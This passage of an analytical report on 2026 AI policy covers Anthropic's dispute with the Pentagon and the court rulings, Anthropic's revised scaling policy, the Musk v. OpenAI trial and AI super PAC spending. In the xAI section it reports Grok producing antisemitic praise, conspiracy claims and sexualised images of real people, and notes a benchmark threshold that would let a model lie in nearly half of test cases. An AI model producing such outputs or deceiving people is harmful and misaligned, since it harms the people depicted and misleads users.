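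The law Hegseth relied on defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Amodei said the government had never applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press.

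The first argument failed in court. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and cannot see what users type into it. On the second argument, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, but suggesting it is far from sabotage. The day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he considered Amodei a saboteur. Scientific American reported that, before the break, a senior official had said the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

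### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

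The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker than that list. It allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using purchased data, which Amodei had warned about. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

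OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The published extracts do this clearly for only one policy, a directive on autonomous weapons that they cite by its 2023 date.

OpenAI had a better argument about enforcement. It runs its models on cloud servers, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff, so it might notice a violation. Anthropic had only a contract term and could not see whether the Pentagon kept to it. But OpenAI's arrangement also gives it more power to interfere than Anthropic ever had. Officials accepted that arrangement in the same week that they called Anthropic dangerous for supposedly having such power, so they apparently cared more about who had the final say on lawful uses than about technical control.

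Amodei attacked OpenAI's deal in a 27 February message to his staff, which The Information published on 4 March. According to Lin's order, he called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. "Safety theater" fairly describes the first contract wording, but is less fair to the cloud safeguards, which could work. To show that OpenAI lied, Amodei needed evidence that it knew its statements were false, and the contract extracts contain none.

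OpenAI was more polite in public. It wrote that it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also complained that "other AI labs", plainly including Anthropic, had reduced their guardrails and relied on usage policies. But it told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That objection is credible because OpenAI stood to gain if the government severely harmed a competitor.

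### The court rulings

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. In San Francisco, Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March. MacKenzie's *Court Blocks Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as rejecting "an Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it.

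Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond what the supply chain law allows. She rejected a claim about the separation of powers and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

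In Washington, D.C., however, Anthropic lost its case against a designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by that law. Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

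On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

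If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, but the government cannot enforce the wider ban on Anthropic's business with contractors and other agencies. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

### Who may limit military use

When he announced the designation, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The institute wants officials who answer to voters to keep making decisions about the conduct of war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

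This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and Congress can ban autonomous weapons or the purchase of personal data. If every frontier company adopted the same two limits, a handful of executives would in effect decide what the American military could do with AI, and voters could not remove them.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was entitled to choose suppliers closer to its views. He offered to help it move to another supplier. But he claimed the right to refuse work. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if the model doesn't suit the government, it can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, so Anthropic could veto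 some uses of its own product but not a military operation.

Anthropic's case is stronger for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mostly because the technology was too unreliable for the job, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. His objection to surveillance was mainly a political judgment that some legal surveillance should be illegal. Anthropic may refuse to take part for that reason, as any supplier may, but knowing how to build AI gives it little special authority on the question. The slowness of the law is a reason for Congress to act, and a fair reason for a company to hold back until it does.

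The government's claim was weakest where it went beyond choosing another supplier. Winning an election gives officials the right to use the powers the law grants them, but a law about saboteurs in military computer systems did not let Hegseth bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

### The old and new promises to halt

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The October 2024 version retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

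In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following, on its own, its recommendations for the industry.

| | Versions of 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations |
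| What competitors do | Makes no difference to the promise | Decides whether the promise applies |
| First situation for a delay | | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close |
| Second situation for a delay | | All competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are worse |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls, which Anthropic left largely undefined for the highest levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is under control |

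The new policy leaves a large gap. Anthropic has made no promise to delay if it and a careless competitor are about level and both are close to a very powerful model, because it would have no clear lead and not every competitor would have strong safeguards. Yet this is when companies would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either situation has arisen, and its first promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

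After questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it goes a little further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" in those circumstances, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

The rewrite did add some useful duties. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and get an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies largely by the risks from competitors. Anthropic also promised to keep its existing protections against the use of Claude for chemical and biological weapons.

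Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The limits on surveillance and weapons were in a separate usage policy, and Anthropic kept them. The documents therefore don't support the suspicion, prompted by the new policy's date, that Anthropic was trying to placate Hegseth.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high. Second, federal politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting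 a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's spirit. It deserves some credit for changing the promise openly instead. It also argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

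That last argument is reasonable, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use it. If three companies all reason this way, none of them will stop, even if each would prefer that all three did. The argument also depends on Anthropic being the more careful company, which is disputed.

Critics can also fairly object to the timing. Anthropic conceded that the situation in which a lone pause would make the world less safe "has not yet arisen". Two weeks earlier, when it released a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had judged that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research but said that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. The company therefore dropped the promise as it approached the point where the promise might have constrained it. A supporter can reply that the best time to correct a bad rule is before it applies, but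 the purpose of this rule was to settle the question before the company came under pressure to decide it differently.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected this kind of reaction. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he acknowledged a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

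Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word. But it also means that the original promise was always weaker than it looked. For two and a half years Anthropic had a reputation as a company that had bound itself to stop, and Karnofsky admits that people could easily get that impression.

### What a revisable promise is worth

Under the new policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give advance notice, and no outsider can block a change.

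Anthropic had changed the policy before when a rule began to constrain it. In 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the security standard had to stop. It gave reasons for both changes. Rushed tests can be worse tests, and it argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the dangers this standard addressed. But a company that writes its own rules can usually find a reason to change one that becomes inconvenient.

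Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, tightening some parts and loosening others. In April it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to be able to replace scarce experts, not just help a team significantly, but the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far greater harm. In July Anthropic promised complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

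Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. One way for a model to qualify is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. The company clarified in July that it means the overall rate. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, AI is responsible for half of all progress but this test is not met. Anthropic has a sensible reason for the definition, since it wants to catch the point at which AI development starts to accelerate out of control. But the definition also makes it less likely that Anthropic will ever have to delay a model.

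A promise that a company can revise still has some value, because breaking or weakening it in public embarrasses the company and may drive away customers and staff. If that damage would cost Anthropic $1 billion, to use an invented figure, the company would probably keep the promise when doing so costs $200 million. If keeping it costs $10 billion, a company that cares only about money will not. Revisable promises therefore work best for cheap precautions. Anthropic's did lead to some, and the company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests about biology. Such promises work least well for halting a leading model while competitors carry on, which is about the most expensive precaution there is.

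The refusal in February was also expensive. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, a very small share of Anthropic's revenue, but Amodei knew when he refused that Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Standing up to the government may have won Anthropic some admirers, but a company that wanted only money would more likely have signed. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss to keep a limit they believe in.

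It is much weaker evidence that they would halt a dangerous model. Amodei believed that the two limits were right, whereas Anthropic has now said that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The limits and the commitment to pause also protect people from different things, so keeping the limits does not make up for loosening the commitment to pause. After February 2026, someone who worried mainly about government surveillance should trust Anthropic more, but someone who had relied on it to stop if it could not make a model safe should trust it less.

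Anthropic could make its promises harder to revise by announcing any weakening six months in advance or by giving the trust a veto over it. Legislators could also set some of the standards themselves. Under SB 53, a company can reduce its risk of a fine by rewriting its framework before breaking it. A contract is harder to revise because neither side can change it alone. But when a contract comes up for renewal or expansion, the stronger side can demand new terms, as the Pentagon did within months of signing an agreement that included Anthropic's limits.

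## The Musk v. OpenAI trial

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years on the understanding, he says, that it would remain a non-profit devoted to developing AI safely. The promise he describes was not written into a contract, which makes it harder to enforce. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake" and called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires", according to Fortune (2025). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk and Sam Altman each told the jury, in effect, that he had tried to protect OpenAI's mission from the other.

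### What Musk claimed and wanted

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Musk left its board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. He sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a federal one in August.

The federal complaint originally contained 26 claims, but the trial covered only two against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk had dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The first remaining claim was breach of charitable trust, which means taking money given for a particular charitable purpose and using it for something else. The second was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of helping with the breach.

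Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January 2026 his lawyers asked for more than $100 billion from the OpenAI non-profit. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing that this money would have gone to Musk himself. His damages expert had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value. The most he sought from all the defendants combined was $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had given.

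On 7 April Musk asked for the money to go to the non-profit instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and supervise its future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI's lawyers called this a "legal ambush".

Musk's decision to give up a personal claim to $100 billion is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it appears. Most legal analysts expected him to lose, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so he was giving up only a small chance of being paid. His new demands would also have done enormous damage to a competitor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, that reversing the restructuring and returning the money would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI.

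OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that it needed investors' money to compete with Google DeepMind. It also argued that he had sued too late, and only because he had failed to get control. "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," its lawyer William Savitt told jurors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

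### Testimony about Altman

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence about Altman and safety. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, and she testified that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also complained more broadly that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

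Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has an interest in the outcome. But she testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her concerns, which makes a grudge less likely. Her account resembles Helen Toner's complaint that Altman misinformed the board about which GPT-4 enhancements a safety committee had approved. The two accounts describe different incidents, though they are not fully independent, because Murati had shared her concerns with the board before it fired Altman in 2023. Together with the testimony of Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, they are fairly strong evidence that senior colleagues could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews.

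Jurors heard little about OpenAI's formal answer to these complaints. After the 2023 crisis, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and reported that it had found no conduct requiring Altman's removal. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because Gonzalez Rogers did not want a second trial about the investigation. OpenAI has published only a summary of the findings, so the public cannot judge them either.

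### Testimony about Musk

Musk told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided that he controlled it. For six weeks in August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to agree on a new structure for OpenAI. In early 2018 Musk suggested either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the others refused.

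Some of the record favours Musk. When the 2017 talks broke down, he told the others by email to start their own company or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. So Musk would accept a for-profit company under his own control but otherwise wanted a non-profit. He may have taken that position because he sincerely feared what others would do with AI, or simply because he wanted to be in charge.

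Altman testified that he and the others founded OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AI that can outperform people at most tasks), "no matter how good their intents are". This is a good argument against giving Musk control, but it applies equally to Altman, whose board fired him in 2023 and lost its power within days.

Musk's lawyers had asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI, the company he founded in 2023. She allowed evidence about how far xAI competed with OpenAI, writing that "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". It was fair to question his motives, because he was asking jurors to take his word about private conversations and what he knew at the time.

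During cross-examination, Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's models, which means training its own on their output. Musk answered "partly", and suggested that all AI companies did the same. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Ostrovsky he would find it "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. Musk's admission fits poorly with his complaint that OpenAI's leaders took something that was not theirs, although using a rival's output does not make a model dangerous.

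Musk testified that general AI was so risky that a non-profit should develop it, free of the pressure to make money. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, jurors also heard that he had called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the man warned that racing to build general AI could be unsafe.

The trial did not assess how dangerous AI is. Gonzalez Rogers allowed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, to tell jurors about the risks of AI and companies' strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction without adopting them.

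### A decision about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it at once and dismissed both claims. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim about the charitable trust.

The time limits for suing were two or three years, depending on the claim. Since Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, the longer limit reached back only to August 2021. Jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk had described three phases of growing suspicion, the last starting around 2022. According to The Ringer (2026), old tweets, emails and a term sheet suggested he had felt betrayed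 years earlier.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. A claim can be true even if it is filed too late, so the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. The verdict does damage Musk's account of when he realised what was happening, and it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid its plans from him. OpenAI could still have broken its promises without hiding that it was doing so.

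Musk said on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) quotes him as writing that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and "the only question is WHEN they did it!", though no court has found that they stole anything.

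Musk's appeal looks difficult, because when he learned of the plans is a question of fact and Judge Gonzalez Rogers saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The jury's advisory role could complicate the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeals judges would have to review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

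Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI. In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear another case in March 2027, over an alleged plan by Apple and OpenAI to monopolise the chatbot market, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Neither case concerns a charity or safety, which supports Savitt's description of Musk as a competitor using the courts, though Musk may also have a genuine grievance.

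### xAI's conduct

Musk has the control at xAI that he failed to get at OpenAI, so if he is more trustworthy on AI safety, xAI's conduct should show it.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has had several serious public failures. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, blamed a faulty update, and released its next model, Grok 4, within days. Around New Year 2026, X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, from ordinary photographs. X first limited the image tool to paying customers, and tightened it further only after regulators in several countries intervened.

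Every large chatbot company has had failures, and Grok's happened on a public social network. The first two failures could have been mistakes that xAI corrected. The images are harder to excuse, because misuse of such a tool was easy to predict and the company's first response left it available to paying users.

xAI's written policy is also weak, as SaferAI's low mark suggested. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 does contain a numerical limit on dishonesty. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true, the model must be dishonest less than half the time. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

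At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers also raised Musk's opposition to state AI laws. xAI is challenging a California law that makes companies disclose what data they used to train their models, and a trial court refused to block the law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The challenge doesn't necessarily conflict with Musk's earlier support for SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes, because a person can want rules about catastrophes without wanting to publish training data. But it makes it harder for him to complain that OpenAI is no longer open.

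Musk changed his opinion of Anthropic, another competitor, midway through the trial. He had called it "woke" and "evil", but on 6 May xAI announced that Anthropic would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres. Musk then wrote that he had met people at Anthropic and "no one set off my evil detector", as Ostrovsky reports. He may have learned something from meeting them, but listeners should give his new opinion little weight because he changed it when Anthropic became a customer.

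### OpenAI's promises and its present structure

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They have since changed the organization's structure twice.

| | 2015 | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Non-profit | Non-profit controlling a company | Non-profit controlling a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit |
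| Investors' returns | None | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors | No cap |
| Non-profit's financial share | Everything | Everything above the caps | About 26% at first, later 22.5% |

The first change was probably necessary for OpenAI to stay among the leading companies. Donations of $38 million could not have paid for the computing it used later. The change also made the non-profit rich. In May 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion, the non-profit's share was worth roughly $200 billion. But the founders had promised that OpenAI would be free of the need for financial returns, and it now depends on investors who expect them. Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion. He testified that the mission was his first priority, but he had considered in a private journal how to make a billion dollars.

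OpenAI also publishes much less of its research than its name suggests, but Musk's complaint about this is weak. In January 2016 Sutskever emailed him that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Withholding dangerous methods can be a safety measure, though it also protects a company's lead.

The most important question is whether the non-profit could stop the company from doing something profitable but dangerous, and on paper it can. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the 2025 restructuring for more than a year and negotiated changes before letting it proceed. Delaware's attorney general said that the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, and that a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release. The approval of elected officials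 with legal authority over OpenAI gives the structure a legitimacy that neither founder could give it alone.

Jurors did not hear about the two regulators' decisions, because nobody from either office was due to testify and Musk's lawyers could not have questioned them. Both regulators found the arrangement acceptable after changes, but that does not mean it will work. Local News Matters notes that the boards of the non-profit and the company are identical except for one person. Directors who have just approved the company's plans are unlikely to overrule them as members of the non-profit's board.

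OpenAI has therefore kept the form of non-profit control but given up most of what made the founders' original promise unusual, whether or not that broke any law.

### Hypocrisy and error

Gonzalez Rogers told one of the lawyers that "this entire trial is a giant irony", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described both sides as surrendering the "moral high ground". Lawyers and commentators often presented evidence of hypocrisy, which damages the person making a claim, together with evidence of error, which damages the claim itself. Readers can usually separate the two by asking whether the evidence would still weaken the claim if a stranger had made it.

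Musk owns xAI, bid to buy OpenAI, came to view Anthropic more favorably, and signed a call to pause AI training within weeks of setting up xAI. These are good reasons not to let him run OpenAI and not to take his word for what happened there, but they do not help OpenAI show that it kept its promises. If California's attorney general had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, none of these facts about Musk would be relevant to whether it had done so.

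Musk's proposals of 2017 and 2018 would matter whoever had sued. If the largest donor was himself suggesting a for-profit company, that is evidence about what the founders had agreed and whether they had ever promised to remain a non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers were right to make the proposals central to their case, although Musk's email asking for a commitment to the non-profit is evidence against them on the same question.

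Hypocrisy can be weak evidence that a person's stated view is wrong. Musk says general AI belongs in a non-profit, but he founded xAI as a for-profit company. It began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for putting profit first. He may simply want money or power, but he may also have concluded that a non-profit cannot raise enough money to compete, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its own for-profit structure.

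The evidence about Altman's candour also bears on OpenAI's safety oversight, not only on hypocrisy. OpenAI asks the public to trust it because a non-profit board and internal safety bodies can stop a dangerous release. If Altman misinformed colleagues about which models needed a safety review, as Murati and Toner testified, those bodies may not know when to act. Murati's testimony does not show that any model was unsafe, and a company led by an untruthful person can still build safe models.

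## Rival election spending by AI companies and investors

While Greg Brockman was defending himself against Musk in court, he was one of the main donors to a campaign to elect politicians who favour light regulation of AI. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave money to a rival campaign for stricter rules. Both campaigns work through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms.

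### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reports that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding and that its aims are close to David Sacks's. The network supports a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. It copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Leading the Future spends on Democratic candidates through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through another called American Mission.

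Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles these filings, shows that the network had raised $80.8 million by early December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four donors supplied about 93% of the total.

Almost all of it was therefore personal money. Brockman says he gives in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. But he has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, and Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI. The distinction between personal and company money matters for deciding whether OpenAI itself took part, but much less for judging whether the donors had a financial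 interest in the result.

The filings do not cover all of Leading the Future's funding. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In April the network announced that its groups had raised more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main super PAC had reported only $75.5 million by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

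### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has one super PAC for each party, but its parent is a non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February, saying that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. It says that Public First Action cannot use either donation to influence an election.

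Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the main Public First super PAC, and that five other Anthropic employees together gave about $2.15 million.

Anthropic's condition keeps the company's money out of campaign advertisements, but the donation can still help pay for them indirectly. For example, a non-profit with $40 million from other donors might plan to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic gave it $20 million for education, it could move $10 million of the other donors' money from education to elections and still split its budget evenly, with $30 million for each. Non-profits of this kind are not allowed to make elections their main activity, so money for education also lets them spend more on elections.

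Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic, and the group does not name its other donors. By spring it had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. Transformer called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparent AI companies was hiding who funded its political spending. Leading the Future, which opposes stricter AI rules, disclosed more about where its election money came from.

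| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, up to 22 October |
| Largest known personal donations | $75 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | About $3.15 million from Amodei and five other Anthropic employees |
| Known company money for elections | Small sums, including $100,000 from an affiliate of the AI company Perplexity | None from Anthropic |
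| Known company money for other political work | None disclosed | $40 million from Anthropic |

The figures for Public First are less reliable. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $12.9 million in receipts but $23.3 million in spending, so its record of donors is evidently incomplete.

### The New York primary

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a part of Manhattan so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat.

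Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic committee spent $13.2 million supporting him. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also backed him. City & State New York (2026) cites a total of about $18 million spent for Bores, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher.

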